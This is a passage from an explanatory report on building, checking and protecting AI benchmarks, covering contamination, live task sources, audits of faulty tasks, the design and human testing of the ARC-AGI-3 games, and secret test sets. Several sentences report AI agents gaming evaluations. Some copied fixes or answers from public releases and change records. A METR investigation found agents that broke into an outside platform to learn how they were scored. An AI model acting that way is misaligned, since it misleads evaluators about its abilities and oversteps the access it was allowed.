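The same analysis suggests that the low scores partly reflect overlooked details. In Zhong and colleagues' own run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, and about three-quarters of those misses were failures to follow a local rule. When the researchers had the model list the document's rules before writing its answer and then check the answer against the list, it completed 28.1% of the tasks. Overlooking a required label is a real weakness in a model that people rely on at work, but it differs from being unable to learn an invented legal system.

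CL-bench is also a fixed set. Anyone can download the tasks and their grading criteria from its repository page, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, so the imaginary country's laws may end up in the training data of later models. The team followed it with CL-bench Life, which has 405 tasks based on messy everyday material like group chats, personal notes and fitness records. This new kind of context renews the benchmark better than 500 more manuals would have, but each such renewal requires experts to start again.

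### Contest problems and recent texts

A live benchmark is one whose maintainers add or replace tasks on a schedule. They can avoid most of the cost of new tasks by collecting what people produce anyway. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues released in 2024, takes problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem carries the date of its contest, and evaluators count only problems published after a model's developers finished collecting its training data.

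Researchers can also use the dates to look for contamination. If a model does well on problems published before a certain month and much worse on later ones, it may have seen the earlier ones in training. Jain and colleagues found such a drop in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward, around the time the models were released. The later problems could also have been harder, but that would not easily explain a sudden drop at that point for one family of models.

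By its sixth release, in 2025, LiveCodeBench had grown to 1,055 problems, or about 44 for each month since it began collecting. That was enough to keep ahead of leaks but not to keep the test difficult, since the best models of 2025 were already solving about four-fifths of the recent problems. Contest organizers write for human entrants, whose ability changes little from year to year, so new problems stay at roughly the same level while models improve.

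LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues also released in 2024, covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Its questions come from sources such as recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and film summaries, and every question has an answer that a program can check. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole set would be new after six months. They also promised new types of task and harder versions of old ones. No model reached 70% in the published results, but those models are long out of date.

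White and colleagues first called their test "contamination-free" and later changed this to "contamination-limited". The second term is more accurate because a test whose questions are gradually replaced over six months always contains some that are several months old, and a model trained last month may have seen them.

### New faults in software

Software projects constantly produce new tasks as users find faults and programmers repair them. The original SWE-bench is a fixed collection of 2,294 such problems from 12 projects. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that 850 of them are from Django, a tool for building websites. A model that knows Django well therefore has a large advantage.

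Two projects from 2025 automated the collection. SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at the company Nebius, and Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live both look for repairs that came with tests. A language model works out how to install the program as it was before the repair, and the system runs the tests on both versions. If some tests fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one, the problem can become a task. SWE-rebench gathered more than 21,000 tasks this way. Its ranking marks a result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model.

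SWE-bench-Live began with 1,319 problems reported since 2024, from 93 projects. The best combination of agent and model solved about 19% of them, but the same combination solved about 43% of SWE-bench Verified. Leaked answers and the wider range of projects may each account for some of the difference. Some of the 93 projects are harder to work with than the famous ones in the original test.

Automatic collection can easily keep pace with training, but it can't ensure that the tasks are sound. OpenAI judged about 30% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro faulty even though people had helped prepare them, and a pipeline with less human supervision is unlikely to do better.

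Agents with internet access can also find solutions during a test, even if they never saw them in training. On Senior SWE-bench, a test of advanced programming tasks listed in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, agents repeatedly copied fixes from newer releases of the same software on public download sites. The organizers removed five tasks from the score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the remaining tasks with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. A task is protected from online agents only until someone publishes its solution, and tasks collected from repaired faults have published solutions from the start.

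### Events that have not happened yet

Models can't have seen the answers to forecasting questions, because the answers don't exist yet during the test. In ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, models estimate the probability of future events. Some questions come from prediction websites, and a program writes others from regularly updated data, such as whether a share price or an economic indicator will be higher on a given date. New question sets appear every two weeks. The organizers record each model's answers and score them once the outcomes are known.

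If a question asks about an event that hasn't happened yet, its answer can't be in any training data, and an agent can't find it by searching the internet. Questions about events that happened after an older model was trained don't give the same protection, because the model's searches may return pages written after the event.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

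B = (p − o)²

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

In the first published results, expert forecasters with strong track records did better than every model. They still led in an October 2025 update, with an average difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the forecasters may no longer be ahead.

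Chance makes the scores noisy. Suppose the true probability of every event is 70%, and one model always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first model's expected score is better by only 0.01, but on any single question the difference is either 0.07 in its favor or 0.13 against it. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Real questions are often not independent, because one fall in the stock market can settle dozens of them. Testers then need more questions or more time.

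Testers also have to wait for the events they ask about. A question about next week gives a result quickly but often has an obvious answer, while a model may be retired before the answer to a question about next year is known. A model can also look like a good forecaster by repeating the current user estimates that prediction websites publish. Organizers can report results separately for questions that have no public estimate.

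### What the supplies cost

| Supply | Cost per task | Rate of supply | Usual novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt games | About 30 minutes of one person's time | Hundreds a month per reviewer | New levels and details in a known game |
| Expert-written contexts | About 5 hours of expert time | About 30 tasks a month per full-time expert | Invented facts and rules |
| Contest problems | Little, since the organizers wrote them | About 44 a month in LiveCodeBench | New combinations of known techniques |
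| Software faults | Mostly computing | Thousands, if automated | New code, familiar kind of work |
| Forecasts | Little, but with a long wait | Hundreds every two weeks | Answers that nobody knows |

Tasks are cheapest to obtain when somebody else has already invented them. Contests also provide a human baseline, since many people attempted the same problems under the same time limit. For rebuilt games and invented laws, testers have to recruit and pay people to get that baseline.

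Expert work costs the most, but it gives the designer the most control over what is new. An expert can write a law that contradicts every real legal system, whereas someone collecting software faults can only use the ones that programmers report. If experts earned $50 an hour, another set the size of CL-bench would cost about half a million dollars. That is a lot for most university groups, though not for a leading AI company, and the designer would have to spend it again each time the tasks leaked.

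### Why a recent task may be a familiar one

The date of a task shows when somebody wrote it down, which can be long after people learned to solve problems of that kind. Suppose a programming contest last weekend included a problem about finding the cheapest route across a city with toll roads, given a voucher that cancels one toll. The story is new, and no website had the answer before the contest. But an experienced programmer would picture two copies of the map, one for before the voucher is used and one for after, with one-way links from the first to the second. The problem is then an ordinary search for the cheapest route, which a method from 1959 can solve. Models' training data contains thousands of explanations of this trick.

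Other live sources have the same weakness. In one LiveBench task, a model reorders the shuffled sentences of a film summary. Using this year's films stops the model from remembering the plot, but the task still requires the same skill. Companies publish earnings every quarter, so a forecaster can often do well by checking how frequently similar companies have beaten expectations. In Chollet's terms, these tasks have low developer-aware generalization difficulty, because the solver already has most of the solution.

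Comparing scores on tasks from before and after the training cutoff doesn't reveal this kind of familiarity. A model that has practiced the standard techniques will do equally well on both, and so would one that can handle entirely new kinds of problems. Similar scores are therefore good evidence against leaked answers but almost no evidence about whether the model can learn something new.

Testers could better judge how new a problem is by looking at its solution as well as its date. Before giving models a new set of contest problems, they could ask a few experienced contestants to name the technique each one requires. Problems whose technique all the contestants recognize immediately would go into one score, and those that puzzle them into another. The second group would probably be small, perhaps a few problems a month, so collecting enough for a reliable comparison would take much longer.

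## Checking that a new task works and that people can solve it

Before using a new task, testers need to check that it runs, that a solution exists and that the solver gets enough information to find it. They also need to check that the scorer accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, that solvers can't pass by using an unintended trick, and that the difficulty suits the test. Programs and language models can now do much of this work. But auditors in 2026 found serious faults in many tasks that experts had already reviewed.

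### Faults in well-known benchmarks

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and later SWE-Bench Pro, the two sets of programming problems described earlier. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent does jobs on a computer by typing commands. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes corrections to FrontierMath, a set of hard problems written by mathematicians. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields.

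| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not reliably solve | 59% faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | About 30% faulty |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 31% needed repair |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% corrected or removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 46% repaired, 28% still uncertain |

The first figure is high partly because OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the full set would be faulty. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had also gone through human review, checks by language models and a search for exploits.

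*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. These are a language model's judgments, so the true rates may be higher or lower. In a test on Terminal-Bench, an older model found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had identified independently. Another 10 of its findings did not fully match the maintainers' list, though some of these may have been real faults that the maintainers had missed.

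Faults in tasks usually lower scores. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. Repairing Terminal-Bench raised some agents' scores by more than 10 points and moved some agents by up to three places, but the overall ranking hardly changed. A faulty test can therefore rank models fairly well but measure their abilities poorly.

### Running the task and proving that it has a solution

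The easiest check to automate is whether a task runs. *PlayTrain* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes JavaScript games and a script confirms that each one accepts moves and displays properly. All the games in its experiments passed at the first attempt, but people may still discover during play that a game differs from the intended design. *GameGen-Verifier* (2026) addresses part of this problem by putting a running game into chosen situations, so that a program can test a rule that applies late in the game without playing well enough to get there.

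Testers can also check that their checks work. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program-writing system that first recreated 38 known games with trusted versions, such as chess and backgammon. All 38 passed checks for legal moves, proper endings and fair scoring, and the system then produced 360 new games. This is a sensible precaution, but language models are trained on a lot of text about chess, so they may make more mistakes when the rules are new.

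People are still useful for catching faults that don't stop a task from running. For *JFinBench* (2026), a test made from recent Japanese finance exams, human reviewers found that software had confused numbered conditions in a question with its answer options. The software had also copied "continued on the next page" into the text of some questions.

A task can also stop working after release. Of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench, 43% had broken because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or storage were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues rerun the known solution to detect such failures and set each limit to at least 1.5 times what that solution needs. A program can easily repeat this check every week, which makes it one of the most useful checks for a live benchmark.

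A known solution that passes also proves that the task can be solved. For a small puzzle, a program can find a solution by searching every position. For a large one, the designer can record a winning run, and for a two-player game, trained agents can show that either side can win. Otherwise, someone who hasn't seen the answer can try the task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry that builds training tasks for AI companies, and one founder said that if models never solve a task, a successful "blind solve" by a person shows that it is hard but possible.

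### Giving the solver enough information

A task can have a solution that nobody could fairly be expected to find. One problem in SWE-bench Verified describes a single fault in a function for solving equations, but the hidden tests also cover two other faults that programmers fixed at the same time. Models often fixed the described fault but failed because of the other two. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the problems it audited had tests for requirements the description didn't mention.

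The person who wrote a task is badly placed to notice missing information. Wang and colleagues argue that experts take so much for granted that they leave out details without realizing it. Unclear or incomplete instructions caused 65% of the major faults the researchers reported in mathematics benchmarks.

A language model can compare the instructions with the tests and list every requirement that appears only in the tests. Deciding which omissions are unfair is harder. In its review of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave its agents access to the surrounding program, because a good programmer can often infer unstated details from how the rest of the code is written. Five engineers then judged each suspicious task. For games that deliberately hide their rules, the best check is whether new players can learn them from what happens on the screen.

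### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Another problem in SWE-bench Verified requires a change to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The hidden tests load a new function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name will fail. Overly specific tests like these affected 35.5% of the audited problems.

To find faults in a scorer, testers can collect several correct solutions from people who worked independently and check that the scorer accepts them all. They should also submit incomplete and deliberately wrong answers. Automated reviewers seem to be weaker at spotting lenient scorers. For 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the fault that engineers reported most often was a test that could let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1% for automated reviewers. One likely reason is that reviewers look for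 a fault when a solution fails unexpectedly, but a wrong answer that passes looks like a success.

Questions with written answers need a different procedure. For Humanity's Last Exam, outside experts judged each question and answer, and several models attempted the question eight times. If the models repeatedly disagreed with the official answer, reviewers looked more closely. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for faulty questions, and a third group made the final decision. Zhai and colleagues were right not to treat agreement among models as proof, because models can share a mistake.

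Language models are most useful for deciding where people should look first. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, for example, describes BenchGuard (2026), which has a model look for contradictions between a task's instructions, software, reference solution and scorer. It can do this without running the task. In the Terminal-Bench audit, the automated review caught 20 of the 28 faulty tasks and raised 15 false alarms. These figures may overstate the review's accuracy, because it helped to produce the list of faulty tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the June update addressed errors in 42%.

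How much checking a new task needs also depends on how far it departs from one that already works. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that makes new versions of mathematics problems. Experts accepted all 220 of the fresh versions they checked. Of the 2,299 versions meant to be harder, 1,733 (75%) passed the first review and another 454 passed after repair. This complicates renewing a benchmark, because bigger changes are the most likely to produce something new.

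### Looking for tricks

Random play is an easy way to find games that a player can win by luck, but it is little help in finding what a clever player could exploit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a competition using three early games from ARC-AGI-3. The winning program learned to predict which moves would change the screen and then tried those. It completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions, and ARC Prize concluded that some of the games could be beaten without reasoning.

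Other tricks involve the files around a task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied answers to SWE-Bench Pro from the programs' records of past changes. As a result, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped the test from its rankings. Those records are easy to remove once someone notices the problem.

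Before using a task, testers can look for tricks that fool the scorer by telling a strong model to win by any means and having a person read the record of every win. People Barber and Denain interviewed said that making a scorer resistant to such tricks takes many rounds of revision. Testers can't prove that they have found every trick, so they should keep reading winning attempts after release.

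### Setting the difficulty

A task that no current model can solve may be worth keeping if people can solve it, because later models may succeed. Programs can estimate how hard a task is for models by running many attempts, but they can't reliably predict how hard people will find it.

Time limits can make a task difficult for the wrong reason. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared. The original gap mostly reflected a difference in speed. Speed is reasonable to measure, but the designer should choose to measure it deliberately.

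### Designing the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 shows how the checks work together. People designed its games by hand, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasizes that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They have at most five action keys, an undo key and a way to select a cell on the grid. In the game ls20, for instance, the player carries a symbol across a map and must work out how to change it to match another symbol.

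Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and lets the player discover the basic controls. Later levels build on what the player has learned and require several ideas at once, so the designers can't make one just by enlarging an earlier puzzle. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". The public name of each game is only a four-character code, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

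Designers also compared the games by asking whether one program could solve two of them while being at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of the idea behind generalization difficulty, but it mainly catches games with almost the same solution. If the separate programs are 100 lines each, for example, the shared one must have no more than 100 lines.

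The studio then used programs to look for faults. They replayed recorded wins and losses to check that the same moves always had the same result. They also mapped each level by trying the available moves from every position and merging routes that led to the same place. From this map, they can calculate or put limits on the chance that random moves will win. The maximum allowed chance was 1 in 10,000, except on the opening level, where the designers accepted lucky wins. On the first level of ls20, the chance is 1 in 355.

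The map is more informative than random play alone. If an attempt lasts 100 moves, a million random moves make 10,000 attempts. If none of them wins, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that random play has a chance of winning below about 3 in 10,000 per attempt.

### Testing the games on people

About 500 members of the public tested the games at a center in San Francisco. The foundation didn't select them for skill at puzzles or tell them that the study was related to AI. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Players had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. They could restart a level but not return to one they had completed. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, as they had probably misunderstood how the bonuses worked.

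ARC Prize planned to have ten people try each ARC-AGI-3 game. The foundation considered a game for the final set only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level. Games that failed went back to their designers, who studied where players stopped and watched recordings of their moves. In one of the published games, cd82, two of 11 players couldn't get past the second level, while eight finished the whole game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* takes this to mean that the game has a steep start, not that it is too hard overall.

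The rule of two solvers screens out impossible games, but a game can pass and still be hard for most people. With ten testers, a game that only 10% of people could solve would pass about 26% of the time, and one that 40% could solve would pass about 95% of the time. In the 25 published games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Two games had only two solvers each, out of 14 and 12 attempts. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game had some solvers, and doesn't imply that a typical person solved them all.

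According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the studio tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, but it missed at least one flaw. After people and programs had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, the foundation found a level where a wrong early guess ruled out the shortest solution, so a player would need extra moves however well they reasoned afterward. A check for solvability alone would not have caught this, because players could still finish the level.

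### What human testing costs

ARC Prize gives the pay as $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each completed game. If ten people try one game and 42% of them complete it, the cost is:

10 × ($115 / 9) + 4.2 × $5 ≈ $149

The cost would be $128 with no completions and $178 with ten. Each month, testing 100 new games would require 1,000 attempts, or about 111 sessions, and cost about $14,900. These figures cover only payments to testers, not recruitment, rooms, staff or the designers' work.

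Getting 100 good games would cost more, because many candidates fail. If each of the 486 people in the study attended one session at $115, their basic pay came to about $56,000, or $414 for each of the 135 games kept. At that rate, 100 good games a month would cost about $41,000 before bonuses. An AI company or a well-funded foundation could afford that. For comparison, ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on a single run of GPT-6 Astra through its 55 semi-private games.

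### Tasks that no person can solve

Human testing can't show that a task is possible if the task is beyond human ability. Test designers can instead start with a solution and build the task from it. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to find them from the product. A program can also create a four-dimensional maze with a known route and check any other route by following it. In both cases a person can trust the result without being able to solve the task.

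Research mathematics is harder to check because sometimes nobody knows the answer. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions they had already answered in their own research, so they knew people could solve them. They had not yet shared the answers publicly. Experts normally take at least half a year to judge a single written proof. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes graders who met at Harvard for two days to speed this up. Some of the AI answers were still borderline.

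Computers can check proofs written in a formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and written in a formal language called Lean. A model may submit either a proof or a disproof. A program checks whether the submission addresses the exact problem stated, uses only permitted assumptions and follows from them step by step. The program can therefore verify a solution even if nobody has solved the problem before.

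The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the original question. If someone forgot to exclude the number 1, a model might disprove the statement using that case without settling the original question. The proof would be valid, so the checker would accept it. Epoch AI took 50 of its statements from an existing library and had AI write the other 18. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, reviewed each of those 18.

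Allowing disproofs makes it more likely that every task has a solution, but some statements may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual assumptions. Others may have solutions too long for the budget of $300 per attempt. Formal proof also adds work. One recent result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove an earlier theorem that the paper could cite. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, so at least those were possible. Failure on the others could mean that the models are too weak or that the tasks can't be done within the rules.

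For practical tasks, testers may be able to check an answer by simulation. A program could estimate the drag on a new aircraft wing even if no engineer could have designed the wing. However, a model may find a design that exploits an error in the simulation, so testers would want to check the best designs with a second simulator or a physical trial. Forecasts need neither, because testers can check them against later events.

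### Whether checking limits the supply

Checking is probably the main limit on tasks that programs and language models generate. Writing each gg-bench game with OpenAI's o1 cost less than a hundredth of what ten human testers would cost, and most of the games failed the filters. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that experts are fairly easy to find and that the main bottleneck is maintaining quality at a larger scale. Companies like this founder's mostly make tasks for training, but test designers need the same sort of quality control.

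ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception. Its designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to build one, and paying for more testers could not solve that problem. Checking seems to limit the supply of familiar kinds of tasks, but when each task has to be unlike the last, good ideas are also scarce.

Testers can reduce the amount of human testing by using people only after the automated checks and by stopping early. If the aim is just to show that people can solve a game, testing can end after the second success. At the 42% completion rate of the public games, that would take about five people on average instead of ten. However, fewer players give a less reliable human baseline for scoring.

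## Keeping the tasks unseen

A new task starts to become familiar as soon as anyone besides its author sees it. Each person or model that a game is tested on, for example, may remember it or pass it on. Designers can slow this, but the protections tend to make a test more expensive or harder for outsiders to check.

### How a task becomes familiar

Publishing a test is the most direct way for its questions to get into training data, because people soon copy them into code repositories, forum posts and other sources of that data. Developers usually search their training data for well-known tests and delete what they find, but this can fail. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic,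 a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had used ZebraLogic to report how well the model reasons, and has since fixed the error.

A task can also leak during testing. Most leading models run only on their owners' computers, so a tester has to send every question to the company that owns the model. The company then has a copy unless it deletes the question.

A task can lose its novelty without anyone copying it. The training data may contain a different task with the same solution, or developers may train a model on thousands of tasks in the same format.

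### Close variants in training data

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term soft contamination for training on semantic duplicates, items that look different from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. One exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. Olmo's training data includes a function that does the same job by a different method, with almost no text in common.

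The team searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a random 1% of the text from the earlier ones, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each text into a list of numbers and found the training items most similar to each test question. Gemini 3 Flash then examined 100 candidates per question from each of five datasets, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked those that Flash had marked as duplicates.

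They found a duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of a test set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates, because such filters look for shared runs of words or characters. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because any large collection of Python code will contain functions that flatten lists, and MBPP roughly tests the ability to write such functions. The CodeForces figure matters more but is less certain. A problem counts if even one of hundreds of candidates is judged a duplicate, so a few false alarms could raise the total. But the team searched only a small part of the early training text, so it probably missed some real duplicates.

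To measure the effect on scores, the team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then gave it both halves and a control test from a related field. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems told as stories.

| Benchmark and training material | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
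| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, both halves improved equally, so the model must have learned how to handle MuSR problems in general. Training on texts that were only similar in topic had almost no effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that the MuSR gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the control test throughout. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the control score even more than the benchmark score, which looks like ordinary learning.

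The team then tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that a typical MBPP exercise had about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training items. To match that rate for MuSR, they built a training set of 10,000 items that included four duplicates of each of 125 questions. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions when trained on this set than when trained on clean data.

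That is a large effect, but the rate comes from MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if a reasoning test were as widely duplicated as MBPP, not how much contamination raises MuSR scores today.

### Practice on the same format

The earlier example of ARC's color code showed that Gemini 3 Deep Think was familiar with the benchmark's format. The model could have learned the colors from the many public puzzles, so this doesn't mean that secret ones leaked.

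Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that public puzzles alone can spoil a test if the secret ones resemble them too closely, because a model that reasons well can apply what it learned from the public puzzles to the secret ones. They couldn't measure how much this raised the scores.

A similar question arose over the ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. Anthropic had developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. There, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8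 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of that type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the weak result on one game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. The difference between results on the two full tests is better evidence than the result on any single game, but real progress in reasoning would also raise scores by different amounts on tests of different difficulty.

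### Public, semi-private and private sets

Many test makers publish some tasks and hide the rest. ARC Prize publishes a set for practice, uses a semi-private set to test commercial models and reserves a private set for its competition. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in each of the two hidden sets.

The public set lets researchers develop methods and look for faults, but developers can train on it freely. ARC Prize sends the semi-private set to companies' servers during testing, so it requires each company to agree not to retain the data. It also keeps web search off, because a model's searches could leak the puzzles. The drawback is that people normally use these models with search and other tools. The foundation acknowledges some tasks may still leak over time, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

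Only a few trusted parties can access the private set. This is the strongest protection, but it shuts out most commercial models, because their owners would have to hand them over to run on someone else's computers. Secret tasks also need good computer security. In July 2026 AI agents broke into an outside platform, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to an investigation that the evaluation group METR published in August.

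ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores. Developers can practice on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may be becoming familiar too. This is only a rough signal, because the gap will also narrow if models get better at both sets and will vanish once they score close to 100% on each.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so one would expect a lower score on them. Familiarity with the public games could explain the result, but so could chance, because there are only 25 public games and a perfect score on one more adds 4 points. The 5.5-point difference is also well within the 15 points that ARC Prize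 allows before it questions a submission to its ranking.

The AI GameStore team released a smaller share, 10 of its 100 adapted games. Outside researchers can try these to see what the test is like, but ten games are too few to measure a model precisely. Developers can also learn the controls and scoring from them, which is enough to start generating similar games for training. Even without the examples, developers can guess what the other games are like, because the team described how it chose popular games from public charts.

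### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The rule against keeping test data led to a dispute in June 2026. Anthropic required all users of its new model, Claude Fable 5, to let the company store prompts and answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, some evaluators responded by withholding their unpublished questions. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the puzzles.

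A company may need to store questions for 30 days to investigate misuse, and storing them is not the same as training on them. But ARC Prize could not check what happened to the puzzles during that time, and with only 120 in the set, a single leak could compromise all of them. An agreement to store nothing also depends on trust, because outsiders can't easily verify it, but it reduces the risk of an accidental leak because the company no longer has the data.

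ARC Prize did eventually get results for Fable 5, and its *Results* now lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2, listed in November, has scores on all three. The list doesn't include the terms of the tests. ARC Prize's policy in late November still required zero data retention from every provider, so Anthropic probably agreed to an exception. The missing ARC-AGI-3 score may be unrelated, because several models from other companies don't have one either.

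Refusing to test the model protected the puzzles but temporarily left the public without a verified ARC score for one of the strongest models available.

### Using tasks only once

Retiring each task after one use prevents a leak from affecting later results, but this quickly becomes impractical for tasks as expensive as the ARC-AGI-3 games. Between September and November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for 15 models or groups of related models. Giving each a fresh set of 55 games would have required 825 games, about six times as many as the studio had kept in total. At the $414 per game estimated earlier, basic pay for human testers alone would have been about $340,000.

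A competition needs fewer new tasks because all entrants get the same unseen ones. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle consider competitions the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. In the 2025 ARC Prize competition, which Kaggle hosted, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions over about seven months. The teams submitted programs to be run on the hidden puzzles, so they never saw the puzzles themselves.

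Scores alone can still reveal information about hidden puzzles. Teams made about ten submissions on average and could keep any change that raised their score. Over many attempts, this can fit a program to puzzles that nobody on the team has seen. Chollet and colleagues therefore ranked teams on the semi-private puzzles during the competition and used the private ones for the final result.

Faisal reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so anyone can study the methods while the puzzles stay secret. But we can learn little from such a competition about commercial models that run only on their owners' servers. Using ARC-AGI-2 two years in a row also makes it less of a single-use test, since teams had a year to improve their programs for the same format.

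Organizers can also publish the tasks after a competition ends. Anyone can then check the answers and look for faults, but only after people have started relying on the scores. Delayed publication protects only the first round of results, because developers can train their next models on the published tasks.

### Detecting and correcting leaks

One way to detect a leak is to write a fresh version of an old test and compare the scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a non-public counterpart of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which some well-known groups of models had up to 13% lower accuracy. A drop like this suggests contamination, although the new problems could also be slightly harder. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control test alongside each benchmark. The model must already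 score well above chance on the control test. If only the benchmark score rises, the gain may be shallow.

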